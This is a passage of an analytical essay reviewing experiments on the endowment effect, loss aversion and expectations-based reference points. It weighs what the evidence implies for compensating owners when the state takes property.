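People asked to name a selling price in an experiment may ask for more than the lowest price they would accept, as they might when bargaining. Researchers try to prevent this by drawing the actual price at random. A seller who names $4 will sell at any drawn price of $4 or more, and receives the drawn price. Asking for more than their true minimum can't raise the payment, and may prevent a sale they would have liked. But this is an unfamiliar way to trade, and participants may not see why naming their true minimum is in their interest.

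Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, combined the precautions that earlier researchers had used separately. They kept participants anonymous, trained them thoroughly in the pricing method and gave them practice. With these precautions, they found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs.

Later researchers have only partly confirmed this. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a reassessment with the same title, point out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished lottery prices showed a persistent gap under the same procedures. In their own new experiments, they again found no gap for mugs but a clear one for lotteries. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, found a gap for mugs as well. It remained even among people who had made no plainly bad choices in the practice rounds, so misunderstanding is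 unlikely to be its main source. Plott and Zeiler (2011), replying to critics in *The Willingness to Pay*, maintained that researchers can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

Knetsch's swaps avoid the pricing method, but Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, suspected that the procedure still influenced the results. A student might keep a mug because it seems rude to hand back a gift, or because the experimenter's choice of a mug suggests it is better. Students who choose by raising their hands may copy their neighbours. Plott and Zeiler first told students that the item was a gift and had them choose by raising their hands, and most kept what they had. In another version, they explained that a coin toss had decided who got what, and collected the choices on private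 forms. They also moved the students' own items to the front of the room and put the alternative in their hands before they chose. In this version, ownership made no significant difference.

However, moving the items may have changed what students saw as a loss, as well as removing a hint. A student who has just handed back a mug and is now holding a pen might feel that giving up the pen would be the loss. In that case, the experiment would show how easily a reference point shifts, and loss aversion could still be affecting the students' choices.

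Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran a much larger test in ordinary German households, using a long-running national survey whose interviewers always bring a small gift. They registered their plan in advance and followed Plott and Zeiler's recommended procedures for handing over an item. Interviewers showed each household a towel and a notebook, both worth about €5, and gave them whichever one the computer had picked at random. At the end of the interview, they offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half the households should have accepted, but only 32 per cent of some 2,800 did.

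The table compares the swap experiments. In each row, the percentages are the shares of people who ended up with the first item listed.

| Participants | Items | Started with the first item | Started with the other item | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian students (Knetsch's design) | mug, chocolate | 89% | 10% | 79 points |
| US students, gift wording | mug, pen | 84% | 28% | 56 points |
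| US law students, who handled the other item first | mug, pen | 71% | 64% | 7 points |
| German households | notebook, towel | 72% | 38% | 34 points |

The third row comes from a side test by Plott and Zeiler in which only 17 students started with mugs, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The German result is the best evidence that people are reluctant to give up what they have just received, but the effect is less than half the size of Knetsch's, so the procedure or the type of participant probably matters a lot.

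### Traders, tokens and clean air

The endowment effect did not appear in the token markets. A token was a claim to a known amount of cash, so its owner had no reason to value it above that amount. Experienced traders also seem to treat goods this way. The economist John List offered swaps to people at sports-card markets. According to Plott and Zeiler's summary of his 2003 results, people with little market experience tended to keep what he had given them, while experienced traders did not.

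Loss aversion is consistent with this if dealers see their stock as something to sell. But List reported similar results in 2004, when he tested whether experience carries over to new situations. Trading may teach people to see any object as something they could exchange, or people who don't mind parting with things may be more likely to become traders. In the German survey, shareholders were six or seven percentage points more likely than other people to swap their towel or notebook, which is compatible with both explanations.

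Experience does not always remove the effect. Fehr and Kübler cite a 2018 study of Indian companies that used lotteries to allocate shares to investors. Even experienced investors were reluctant to sell shares they had won, though shares are a clear example of a good held for trade.

Two meta-analyses found that the ratio of selling to buying prices is especially large for things people don't normally buy or sell. Knetsch cites a survey in which people wanted 5 to more than 16 times as much to put up with hazier air as they would pay to prevent it. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) reports an average ratio of about 7 to 1 from the earlier of the two meta-analyses, by Horowitz and McConnell (2002).

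In the simple model, a λ of 2 gives a ratio between 2 and 4, not 7. Kahneman and colleagues accept that ordinary loss aversion is too weak to explain some gaps, such as the one Thaler found when he asked people about exposure to a fatal disease. A separate λ for each kind of good could fit any of these ratios, but it would only describe the gap without explaining it.

Researchers keep finding the gap for lottery tickets, which pay out only money, even after the training that removed it for mugs, so the gap depends on more than whether a thing is money. The owner of a token knows exactly what it will pay, but the owner of a lottery ticket does not. Uncertainty about what a thing is worth may therefore matter more than whether it is money.

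### Are loss-averse people more reluctant to sell?

If loss aversion causes the gap, the most loss-averse people should have the largest gaps, and loss-tolerant people should ask less for a thing than they would pay. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 4,000 American adults, each of whom bought and sold lottery tickets. One ticket gave an even chance of about $10 or nothing. The study used tickets so that the prices, like the gambles used to measure λ, would concern money. Someone might mind losing a mug much more than losing money, in which case a λ measured with gambles would not predict their price for a mug.

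On average, people asked for 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68 per cent to buy it. Fifty-eight per cent of people asked more than they offered, 12 per cent named the same price, and 30 per cent asked less. Loss-averse people did not have larger gaps between the two prices than others, whichever of three measures of loss aversion the researchers used. This held even when they left out people who had failed attention checks or hurried through the survey.

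The correlation between people's selling and buying prices was also weaker than loss aversion implies, at only about −0.1. A high λ should raise a person's selling price and lower their buying price, so those who ask the most should offer the least.

Fehr and Kübler found no link either, with a correlation of 0.01 between swapping and loss aversion in German households. Their test is weaker because 94 per cent of respondents turned down at least one imaginary bet that was fair or better, which left few loss-tolerant people for comparison. Two other groups did find a link, one among students at Brown University and the other among German adults who priced a physical object. Chapman and colleagues saw signs of it among students and among the top 5 per cent of scorers on a reasoning test. Perhaps the two tendencies go together in the sort of people who take part in university experiments, but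 not in most other people.

One can reply that aversion to losing a towel and aversion to losing a bet are different forms of loss aversion, each with its own λ. That would preserve the claim that loss aversion causes the endowment effect. But anyone making the property argument would then need a λ for houses, farms or whatever else the state proposed to take, and could not use the average of about 2 from gambles.

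In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, the psychologist Eric Johnson argues that loss aversion is still the simplest explanation for many different findings, and that without it we would have a "zoo of partial explanations". Kahneman told Undark that loss aversion does not appear in every context, that there is an explanation for each exception, and that the idea is probably not falsifiable but is useful. That may be enough for a psychologist looking for a general principle, but a legislator deciding whether to take a particular field from its owner has to know whether the owner's loss is one of the exceptions.

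### Other reasons for a high price

One explanation for the gap between selling and buying prices is that people can ask any price for something they own but can't pay more than they have. The economist Michael Hanemann argued in 1991 that the gap can be large when the good has no substitute. This probably matters for clean air or a family home. It can't explain why people are reluctant to swap a mug for chocolate, because no money changes hands. Nor can it explain why choosers valued the mug so much less than sellers did.

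The German evidence also goes against the idea that poverty makes people reluctant to trade. The richest fifth of households were seven percentage points less likely to swap than the poorest fifth, and households were more likely to swap in the two weeks before payday than in the week after it. Where limited means do explain a gap between what owners ask and what buyers offer, that gap is no reason to leave owners alone. A poor family may offer little for a house that would benefit them greatly, simply because they can't afford more.

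Weaver and Frederick proposed in 2012 that owners are reluctant to sell for less than the market price, even if they have little use for the thing. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to everyone in a room and sells for $6 in the shop. Owners will ask for about $6 and buyers will offer $3, even though nobody is loss averse. If the shop cut its price to $3, the gap should close, whereas an owner who weighed losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) would still want $6.

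Consistent with this reasoning, Lunn and Lunn found that people who placed a relatively low value on an object asked proportionally more to sell it, while people who valued it highly offered proportionally less to buy it. Models based on loss aversion instead predict a constant ratio between selling and buying prices. Lunn and Lunn explain the pattern by supposing that people behave as if other buyers and sellers will come along later, as they usually do outside a laboratory. On this view, an owner who receives the market price for a mug can buy another and is no worse off. This explanation supports compensation at the market price but no extra protection.

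Someone who isn't sure what a mug is worth to them may have a range in mind, say from $3 to $7. According to a theory called cautious utility, they will sell the mug only for $7 or more and buy it only for $3 or less. This would explain why the gap between selling and buying prices is missing for tokens and present for lottery tickets. Chapman and colleagues also favour this theory, along with one about which features of a good attract attention, because it allows a person to have a large gap without being loss averse.

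If the mug turned out to be worth $5, the selling price would have overstated the owner's loss by $2, and the buying price would have understated the recipient's gain by $2. Caution is therefore a reason not to force a sale at a price an official has guessed, but it gives us no reason to think the owner loses more than the recipient gains.

*A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (Gal, 2006) starts from the same uncertainty but explains the gap by inertia. People need a reason to change anything, and someone with no clear preference between a mug and $5 has no reason to trade in either direction. Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter from the Denver or the Philadelphia mint and being offered a swap for one from the other mint. More than 85 per cent chose to keep theirs. Loss aversion does not predict this, because someone who swaps one quarter for another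 loses nothing.

Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, objects that the coins were imaginary and that even a trivial swap takes some effort. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman paid people a nickel for trading. Most then swapped an item for an identical one, but they were less willing to swap it for something different. Gal answers that a nickel is enough to decide between two identical items, but not between a mug and a chocolate bar, which are much harder to compare.

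If inertia explains the effect, ownership should also stop mattering when keeping a thing takes as much action as giving it up. In work Gal and Derek Rucker published in 2018, people who had received a pen or a chocolate bar had to choose actively between keeping it and swapping it for the other. About the same share chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Collins suggests the wording may have moved the reference point, though he dislikes this sort of reply because it can be made to almost any result.

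Gal and Rucker also told people who had been given a mug that they would have to give it back, and asked what they would pay to keep it. If λ is 2, an owner should pay twice as much to keep a mug as a non-owner would pay to get one, since both would be spending money. But owners and non-owners offered similar amounts. Collins describes other versions, on topics such as repairing a phone or keeping a fast internet connection, in which the choices were hypothetical, so nobody faced a real loss.

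The choosers are harder for Gal to explain. They didn't already own the item, so if their preferences were vague between about $3 and $7, one would expect them to settle somewhere in the middle, but they settled at $3.12, very close to the buyers' figure.

The pay-to-keep experiments resemble a legal taking more closely than the classic ones do, because the owner will lose the item unless they act. If inertia explains why owners ask for high prices, the endowment effect gives no reason to think that a taking does extra harm. An owner who had no clear preference between a mug and $5 is about as well off with the $5, even if they would never have bothered to sell the mug.

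People may become attached to a thing because it is theirs, and so like it more. Attachment, unlike loss aversion, should make owners rate the thing more highly even when nobody proposes to take it away. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half a class received pens, and everyone then rated six possible gifts. Later, 56 per cent of the pen owners chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24 per cent of the others. But the owners had not rated pens as any more attractive than the others had. This counts against attachment, at least within a single class, and Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly makes it painful to give the thing up. A reluctance to act would fit the ratings just as well.

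Other results suggest that ownership can affect how people see an object. In 2020, Ziano and colleagues repeated three earlier experiments on whether owning a thing makes people like and value it more. They report that they reproduced the one in Mandel's *Beyond mere ownership* (2002), including its finding that the effect of ownership depends on how much people want to make the deal. Attachment also has time to grow outside the laboratory. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein found in 1998 that people can value an object more the longer they have owned it. Loss aversion alone does not predict that the value will keep rising once a person takes having the object for granted.

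Of these explanations, attachment gives the strongest reason to let owners keep what they have. A family that has lived in a house for thirty years may benefit more from it than a new family would for many years, so transferring the house could lower the total benefit even without loss aversion (λ = 1). The same reasoning gives little reason to protect a sum of money, or a mug that someone received ten minutes ago.

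## Is a loss measured from what people have or from what they expected?

Someone who received a mug ten minutes ago has had little time to grow attached to it, but probably already expects to take it home. In most experiments on the endowment effect, people both have an item and expect to keep it, so the results can't show which of these makes giving it up a loss.

Loss aversion supports laws that protect possession if people measure losses from what they have, but laws that protect expectations if they measure losses from what they expected. In that second case, a tenant farmer who was counting on a new lease would have a claim before getting it, and owners who had long expected to lose their land would have a weaker claim. The answer also affects whether loss aversion is a reason not to give digital minds resources that humans don't own now but expect to own one day.

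### Expectations as the reference point

Economists had usually taken the reference point to be a person's present holdings. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that it is what the person recently believed would happen. In one of their examples, someone misses a concert they had expected to attend. The concert was never among their holdings, so a theory based on present holdings would predict that they feel the same as someone who had never planned to go.

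In the model, a person's utility from an outcome has two parts:

u = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets, r is what they expected to get, and m is the ordinary value of having a thing. The second part, μ (mu), applies the same straight-line value function to the gap between outcome and expectation, then multiplies the result by η (eta), the weight the person gives to gains and losses as such. A gain of x therefore adds ηx, and a loss of x subtracts ηλx.

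A person who was unsure what would happen compares what did happen with every outcome they thought possible, and weights each comparison by how likely they thought that outcome was. Someone who expected an even chance of $100 or nothing and receives $50 is partly pleased that it isn't nothing and partly disappointed that it isn't $100.

λ applies only to the second part, so it overstates how much more a loss weighs than a gain overall. Losing a thing one was sure of keeping lowers utility by 1 + ηλ times the thing's ordinary value, while receiving it unexpectedly raises utility by 1 + η times that value. If η is 1 and λ is 3, the loss weighs 4 and the gain 2, the same ratio as a λ of 2 gives in the simpler model.

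Suppose a plot of land has an ordinary value of 100 to whoever holds it, and losses count three times as much as gains. One owner was certain of keeping the plot. If they keep it, they feel no gain or loss and their utility is 100. If the state takes it, they feel a loss of 100, which counts as 300, so their utility is −300. The taking lowers this owner's utility by 400. Another owner had heard rumours of a new road and put the chance of losing the plot at one half. If they keep it, they have its value of 100 and feel half of an unexpected gain, which adds 50, so their utility is 150. If they lose it, they feel half the first owner's loss, so their utility is −150. The taking lowers this owner's utility by 300.

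| Owner's belief beforehand | Utility if they keep the plot | Utility if they lose it | Cost of the taking | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to keep it | 100 | −300 | 400 | 2 |
| Even chance | 150 | −150 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Certain to lose it | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1 |

The break-even ratios assume that the recipient wasn't expecting the plot. If its ordinary value to the recipient were also 100, they would gain 200. An owner who was sure they would lose the plot misses only the pleasant surprise of keeping it, so the transfer raises the total whenever the recipient values the plot more than the owner does.

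In this model, the timing of a policy can matter as much as its content. Suppose the state needs half the plots in a district where each has an ordinary value of 100. If it takes them without warning, the owners' average utility is −100. If it announces a lottery and the owners have time to absorb the odds, the average is 0. If it names the plots long in advance, the average is 50, which is the ordinary value of the remaining plots divided among all the owners. These figures leave out the distress of first hearing the news. They also measure harm only if the model's utility does, which Kőszegi and Rabin see reasons to doubt, because people may give losses too much attention when they underestimate how quickly they will adapt.

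The model also implies that people can become attached to things they have never owned. Suppose a pair of shoes has an ordinary value of $100 to a shopper, who expects the shop either to give them away or to charge far too much, but the price turns out to be somewhere in between. With the same η and λ, a shopper who saw almost no chance of getting the shoes free will pay about $50 at most, because spending the money feels like a loss. A shopper who saw an even chance of getting them free will pay up to $75, because leaving without the shoes also feels like a loss.

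### Testing expectations separately from ownership

Kőszegi and Rabin point out that people in the earlier experiments could reasonably expect to keep what they had, so the results fit whether losses are measured from possessions or from expectations. They suggest that experienced card traders show little endowment effect because they expect to part with their cards. Plott and Zeiler's procedures may have removed the effect by giving people things without leading them to expect to keep them. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known. A direct test has to vary people's expectations while holding their possessions constant.

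Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster tested this question in a 2011 study. They gave 45 people a mug each and tossed a coin to decide whether each person would have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance to swap it later for a pen. Of those with a 10 per cent chance, who could expect to go home with the mug, 77 per cent chose to keep it, compared with 44 per cent of those with a 90 per cent chance. In a separate experiment, people with a high chance of getting an item valued it 20 to 30 per cent more than people with a low chance.

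However, Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, note that the mug result reversed in a version where 63 people had the same odds but saw no coin toss. Only 38 per cent of those unlikely to be able to swap chose to keep the mug, compared with 71 per cent of the others. Without the coin toss, people may have taken the odds as a hint about what the mug was worth.

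Heffetz and List removed ownership from their experiment. Each of 102 people sat in front of a mug and a pen and tossed a coin that assigned them one of the two. Some had a 99 per cent chance of automatically getting the assigned item and a 1 per cent chance of getting whichever they chose. For the rest, the chances were reversed. A quiz showed that 92 per cent understood the odds at the first attempt. Everyone then named the item they wanted.

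If expectations produce the endowment effect, the coin should have influenced people who were almost certain to get the item it assigned them, and hardly affected the others. Instead, it had less influence on the people who were almost certain. Among them, people assigned the mug were 8 percentage points more likely to choose it than people assigned the other item, compared with 17 points when the coin almost never determined what people got. In a second experiment with 434 people, Heffetz and List found no clear effect of either the coin or the odds of getting the assigned item. Among those almost certain to get it, people assigned the mug were 7 points less likely to choose the mug than people assigned the pen, though the difference could be due to chance.

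In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) tried another method with 930 people, in which the experimenters might force people to swap regardless of what they wanted. They found tentative evidence that expectations have an effect, but small changes in the design altered the results.

### Different people respond in opposite ways

All these tests assumed that everyone is loss averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, argue that this assumption may explain why the results conflict. Many people are loss-tolerant, as the American surveys of gambling found, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model they should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. An average of the two groups could show no effect even if everyone responded. In two experiments, the researchers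 therefore measured each person's λ and then changed what that person expected.

In the first experiment, 500 people at the University of California San Diego decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at each of 30 rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, while others had an even chance of being high or low. Suppose one rate is 20 cents a row and another is equally likely to be 10 or 30 cents. Both average 20 cents, but in the model someone with a λ of 2 will work as though the uncertain rate were 15 cents, because they dislike the prospect of disappointment. Someone with a λ of 0.5 will work as though it were 22.5 cents.

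By this measure, 71 per cent of people were loss averse and 29 per cent were loss-tolerant, which the researchers call "gain-seeking". These figures leave out 47 people whose choices gave no usable estimate. The individual estimates were also rough. Only 39 per cent were loss averse and 11 per cent loss-tolerant to a statistically significant degree, so the other half could have belonged to either group.

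The researchers then offered everyone a 50 per cent chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise, people would receive a fixed payment however much they worked. This payment was nearly always $20 in one condition and nearly always nothing in the other. Someone who expects $20 but earns only $8 from their rows has a loss, which they can reduce by doing more rows. Someone who expects nothing has no such loss to reduce, and doing more rows will make them more disappointed if the work goes unpaid. A loss-averse person should therefore work harder when the fixed payment is likely to be $20, and a loss-tolerant person should work less hard. If the reference point depends only on what people already have, the likely payment should make no difference.

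On average, people did about 26 per cent more work when the fixed payment was likely to be $20. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, though the correlation was only 0.18. Contrary to the model, loss-tolerant people also worked slightly harder, and loss-averse people increased their effort by less than their λ implied. A person's λ measured with ordinary lotteries did not predict their response, which is further evidence against using one λ for every kind of loss.

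The second experiment, on swapping objects, involved 1,024 people in Bonn. The first 607 took part in 2015, before the researchers had registered a plan, and the other 417 in 2018, under a registered plan. The main results appeared in both groups. Each person received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, rated how much they liked and wanted each, and said which they would rather keep. The more a person favoured the object they happened to receive, the higher their estimated λ.

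This method classed 76 per cent as loss averse and 24 per cent as loss-tolerant. An earlier analysis of the same data, *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020), put the loss-tolerant share at 38 per cent. The estimated share therefore depends a good deal on the statistical method.

Everyone then received an object from a different pair and decided whether to swap it for the other. For 603 of them, there was a 50 per cent chance that the experimenters would make the swap whatever they decided. A loss-averse person in this position can't count on keeping the object, but can avoid an uncertain loss by agreeing to swap. A loss-tolerant person should become less willing to swap, because trying to keep the object now brings a chance of an exciting gain.

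On average, the threat of a forced swap made no difference, and about 38 per cent of people chose to swap with or without it. But the researchers estimate that the threat made someone with a λ of 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to swap, and someone with a λ of 2.5 about 21 points more likely. A liking for particular objects can't easily explain this, because the two pairs of objects were different. The inertia that Gal describes can't explain it either, because someone who simply prefers not to act should have no more reason to swap under the threat than without it.

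The fit was far from perfect here too. In the model, the effect should change direction at a λ of 1, but it did so at about 1.5, so some mildly loss-averse people responded as loss-tolerant people should. The threat and people's λ together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in who swapped. In the version of the model the researchers used, people who are free to swap should also choose the object they like better. About half should then have swapped when there was no threat, but only 38 per cent did, and loss-averse people were the least willing. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the model may leave out influences such as attention, anchoring or a reference point that depends partly on what people already hold.

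Goette and colleagues' explanation of the earlier failures is plausible but may not cover all of them. They calculated that an experiment like theirs would need about 2,250 people to detect the average effect reliably. Heffetz and List had far fewer, but they compared more extreme odds, which should have produced a larger effect.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the view that only present holdings matter, but not to show that only expectations do. If holdings and expectations count equally, taking the plot from the owner who saw even odds of keeping it would be a loss of 350, halfway between the 300 in the table and the 400 for an owner who felt secure. An owner who sees a taking coming would then keep part of their claim to extra protection, and someone expecting land they don't yet hold would have a partial claim to that protection.

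These experiments also suggest weaker loss aversion than their λ values might imply. With η set at 1, the average λ was 1.65 in the work experiment and 1.49 in the swapping experiment. Because λ applies only to the gain-loss part of utility, the break-even ratio for a fully expected holding would be about 1.3 and 1.25 respectively, well below 2.

### Does protecting expectations argue in a circle?

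If expectations help set the reference point, the state partly determines how much harm its own takings do. People expect to keep their land partly because the law protects landowners. A legislature that protects land because people expect to keep it is therefore relying on an expectation that its own rules helped create. If land had always returned to the state after fifty years, nobody would expect to keep it longer, and giving it back would not feel like a loss.

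Kőszegi and Rabin's model illustrates this circle. Suppose, with η at 1 and λ at 3 again, that a plot has an ordinary value of 100 to its present holder and 150 to a neighbour. If everyone expects the holder to keep it, moving it costs the holder 400 and brings the neighbour 300, so the total falls. If everyone expects the neighbour to get it, leaving it with the holder costs the neighbour 600 and brings the holder 200, so the total falls again. Whichever rule people expect, departing from it does net harm. Similarly, at many prices the shopper will buy the shoes only if they expected to.

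Once people correctly expect what will happen, the outcome is neither a gain nor a loss to them, so the two rules can be compared by ordinary values alone. The rule that gives the plot to the neighbour is then better, by 150 to 100. Loss aversion therefore gives a legislature no reason to prefer either rule in the long run, though it is still a reason against switching suddenly.

An owner who trusted the law is harmed just as much even though the state created that trust. But the state may be able to avoid much of the harm by changing expectations first, for instance by applying a new rule only to land that people buy after a certain date. It is hard to say how much notice current owners would need. Kőszegi and Rabin think that someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel a loss, and they leave the relevant period to judgement. Campos-Mercade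 and colleagues cite experiments in which reference points adapted quickly, but people may take much longer to get used to losing a family farm.

One reply to the charge of circularity is that some expectations come from long use, whatever the law is. A family that has grazed sheep on the same hillside for generations will expect to graze them there next spring, even if the title deeds name someone else. Holmes had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about things taking root. If use alone can create an expectation, the case for protecting it doesn't rest only on an expectation the law produced.

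The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein's finding about length of ownership doesn't separate the effect of use from the effect of legal title, because their participants were entitled to the object. In *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, Heffetz (2018) investigates the idea that beliefs about probabilities must "sink in" before they act as reference points, and that having held them for a while isn't enough. If that is right, years of grazing might shape what a family counts as a loss more than a new statute would. The same idea might also explain why odds printed on an instruction sheet had so little effect on Heffetz and List's participants.

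However, none of the experiments on expectations involved long use. Heffetz and List's sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and in all these studies the experimenters created expectations by announcing the odds, much as a government might announce a policy. The results are therefore better evidence about expectations that an authority creates than about those that grow from habit. The family's expectation may also depend on authority, because it would be weaker if the landowner had driven the sheep off every few years and the courts had allowed it.

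Long leases might provide a better test. A tenant who has lived in a house for thirty years, always knowing the lease would end, has used it as much as an owner would have, but without the owner's legal expectation of staying. If such tenants feel as much loss on leaving as owners would, long use probably matters in its own right. If they feel much less, most of the owners' extra loss probably comes from what the law led them to expect.

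## Do losses hurt more once they have happened?

Choices about gambles and mugs show only how bad a loss looks beforehand. Evidence that transfers do extra harm because of how losses feel has to come from people who have already lost something. Kahneman wrote in 1999 that researchers did not yet know how far loss aversion applies to experience as well as to choice. Since then, psychologists have found that losses often hurt less than people expect, while economists who track people's incomes have found that losses still lower well-being more than equal gains raise it.

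### Predicted and actual feelings about a bet

An affective forecasting error is a mistake in predicting how one will feel. For example, people often overestimate how unhappy they would be after losing a job or a partner, and for how long. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) proposed that loss aversion is such a mistake and tested the idea in two gambling experiments.

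The first used a game in which a computer ranked the four card suits at random and players guessed which would come top. Of the 54 participants, 25 played, starting with $5 each. The researchers decided at random who would finish $4 ahead and who would finish $4 behind. Players rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes after the game. The other participants watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt.

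The people who only watched expected a $4 loss to change their mood more than a $4 win. The players who lost were much less unhappy than the watchers had predicted. But the winners were no happier than the losers, perhaps because $4 was too little to affect anyone's mood or because 25 players were too few to reveal a difference. If neither outcome had a measurable effect, we can't tell which had the larger effect.

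In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 each and then faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or lose them $3. In a preliminary test, 16 of 21 people had refused this bet. The students predicted how they would feel just after the toss and ten minutes later, then rated how they felt at those times, using 21-point scales for happiness, pleasure, sadness and disappointment. They expected losing $3 to change their mood more than winning $5. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted at both times.

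Some of the students had also predicted what they would think about. Among the dozen or so of these who lost, 63 per cent had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29 per cent did. Three quarters thought about the $2 they still had, though only 42 per cent had expected to.

Kermer and colleagues found no evidence that losing $3 had a larger effect than winning $5. But if the two effects were equally large, each dollar lost would weigh 1.67 times as much as each dollar gained. The experiment shows that people overestimated how bad the loss would feel, but the λ they experienced could still have been well above 1.

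The students could also console themselves easily, because they had begun with a gift. Kermer and colleagues accept this but reply that the students failed to foresee how much the consolation would help. They also concede that losing $7,500 might hurt more than winning $10,000 would please, though probably by less than people expect. A family that has to leave its home may find some consolation too, but not as easily, because the home wasn't a gift.

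It is also hard to predict one person's feelings from that person's choices. In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that the loss aversion people show in their decisions is unrelated to how happy they feel after gains and losses. Someone with a λ of 3 in a gambling task may therefore suffer no more from a loss than someone with a λ of 1. If so, a government could not use such tasks to find out which owners a taking would hurt most.

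### Investors in a volatile market

In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, Merkle (2019) studied people who were risking their own savings. Between 2008 and 2010, 617 clients of a British stockbroker answered at least one of nine quarterly surveys. They reported the return they expected over the next three months and the return they had received over the last three, each as a percentage and as a rating on a seven-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

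Merkle estimated λ by comparing how steeply the ratings changed with losses and with gains. An extra 5 percentage points of expected gain raised the rating by about 0.15, while an extra 5 points of expected loss lowered it by about 0.3. λ for expected returns was about 2.2, depending on the statistical model. For returns that investors had already experienced, it was about 1.2, which was not significantly different from 1.

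These estimates measure losses from a return of zero. When Merkle measured them from the return each investor had forecast a quarter earlier, λ for experienced returns was between 0.93 and 1.03. But a reference point of zero explained the ratings better, so these investors seem to have cared more about losing money than about doing worse than they expected.

The estimates aren't precise enough to show that investors felt losses and gains equally. In most of Merkle's models, the data were compatible with an experienced λ of 1.5, which Bleichrodt and L'Haridon consider plausible for choices. The estimate of 2.2 is also uncertain, because only 173 of some 2,100 forecasts were negative. If pessimistic investors are also unusually loss averse, that would have raised the estimate.

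Merkle then ran a separate study to check that people understood the rating questions. In this study, λ was 3.99 for expected losses and 1.99 for experienced ones. Expectations again exaggerated the asymmetry by about a factor of two, but this time experienced losses still counted about twice as much as gains.

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how reluctant they would be to give up a possession. Merkle cites a 1995 experiment by Loewenstein and Adler in which people did this with an object they did not yet have. An official who has never lived in a threatened house might therefore underestimate what its owners would demand for it. The experiment doesn't show that the owners would be unhappier after losing the house, because people choose a selling price before the loss.

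### Does the starting mood distort the ratings?

Psychologists often ask people to rate a win and a loss on a scale from very bad to very good, with zero in the middle. In *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021) argue that equal and opposite ratings, such as 4 for winning $200 and −4 for losing $200, show equal effects only if people started at zero.

In a 2014 study by Berman and Mellers, 151 people rated their current mood on a scale from −5 to 5. The average was 1.34, and only 17 per cent chose zero. On average, they then rated how they would feel at 4.26 after winning $200 and −3.54 after losing $200. Compared with their current mood, winning would raise it by 2.92 points and losing would lower it by 4.88, about 1.7 times as much. The gain looks stronger if both ratings are measured from zero instead.

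This is a good reason to distrust studies that compare raw ratings, but it does not explain the results of Kermer and colleagues, who subtracted each person's mood before the game. It also does not explain the results of Merkle, who estimated the rating investors would give a return of zero instead of assuming that it lies in the middle of the scale. Mellers and colleagues also mostly use ratings of imagined events, which may contain the forecasting error that Kermer and colleagues describe.

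Mellers and colleagues also found that the starting point can reverse the asymmetry. They asked people to imagine earning either $60,000 or $20,000 and to rate how they would feel if their salary rose or fell by $10,000.

| Imagined salary | Change in mood after losing $10,000 | Change in mood after gaining $10,000 | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | −3.88 | +1.56 | 2.5 |
| $20,000 | −1.49 | +4.55 | 0.3 |

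If we can compare different people's ratings, moving $10,000 from someone on the higher salary to someone on the lower one would raise their total rating by 0.67, even though the better-paid person is strongly loss averse.

The small effect of a loss at $20,000 is hard to accept as a measure of harm, since someone who lost half of that salary might be unable to pay the rent. People in this group already rated their situation at −2.39, so they had less room on the scale to show that a loss would make it worse. Mellers and colleagues doubt that this affected the results, because the average ratings stayed clear of the ends of the scale. But when they asked other participants which change would produce the stronger emotion, 63 per cent of those imagining a $20,000 salary chose the loss. Whether losses or gains appear to have the stronger effect therefore depends partly on how researchers ask.

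### Falls and rises in income

Some national surveys interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare their well-being before and after their income changes. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used such surveys of 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain to test whether a fall in household income changed well-being more than an equal rise.

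Boyce and colleagues measured income in natural logarithms to remove the asymmetry that arises because each extra dollar is worth less than the last. A fall from $50,000 to $45,000 lowers the logarithm of income by about 0.105, and a rise from $45,000 to $50,000 increases it by the same amount. If well-being followed the logarithm of income, these changes would have equal and opposite effects. Any remaining asymmetry would need another explanation, such as loss aversion. But if the value of each extra dollar declines faster than the logarithm implies, that could still account for part of the difference.

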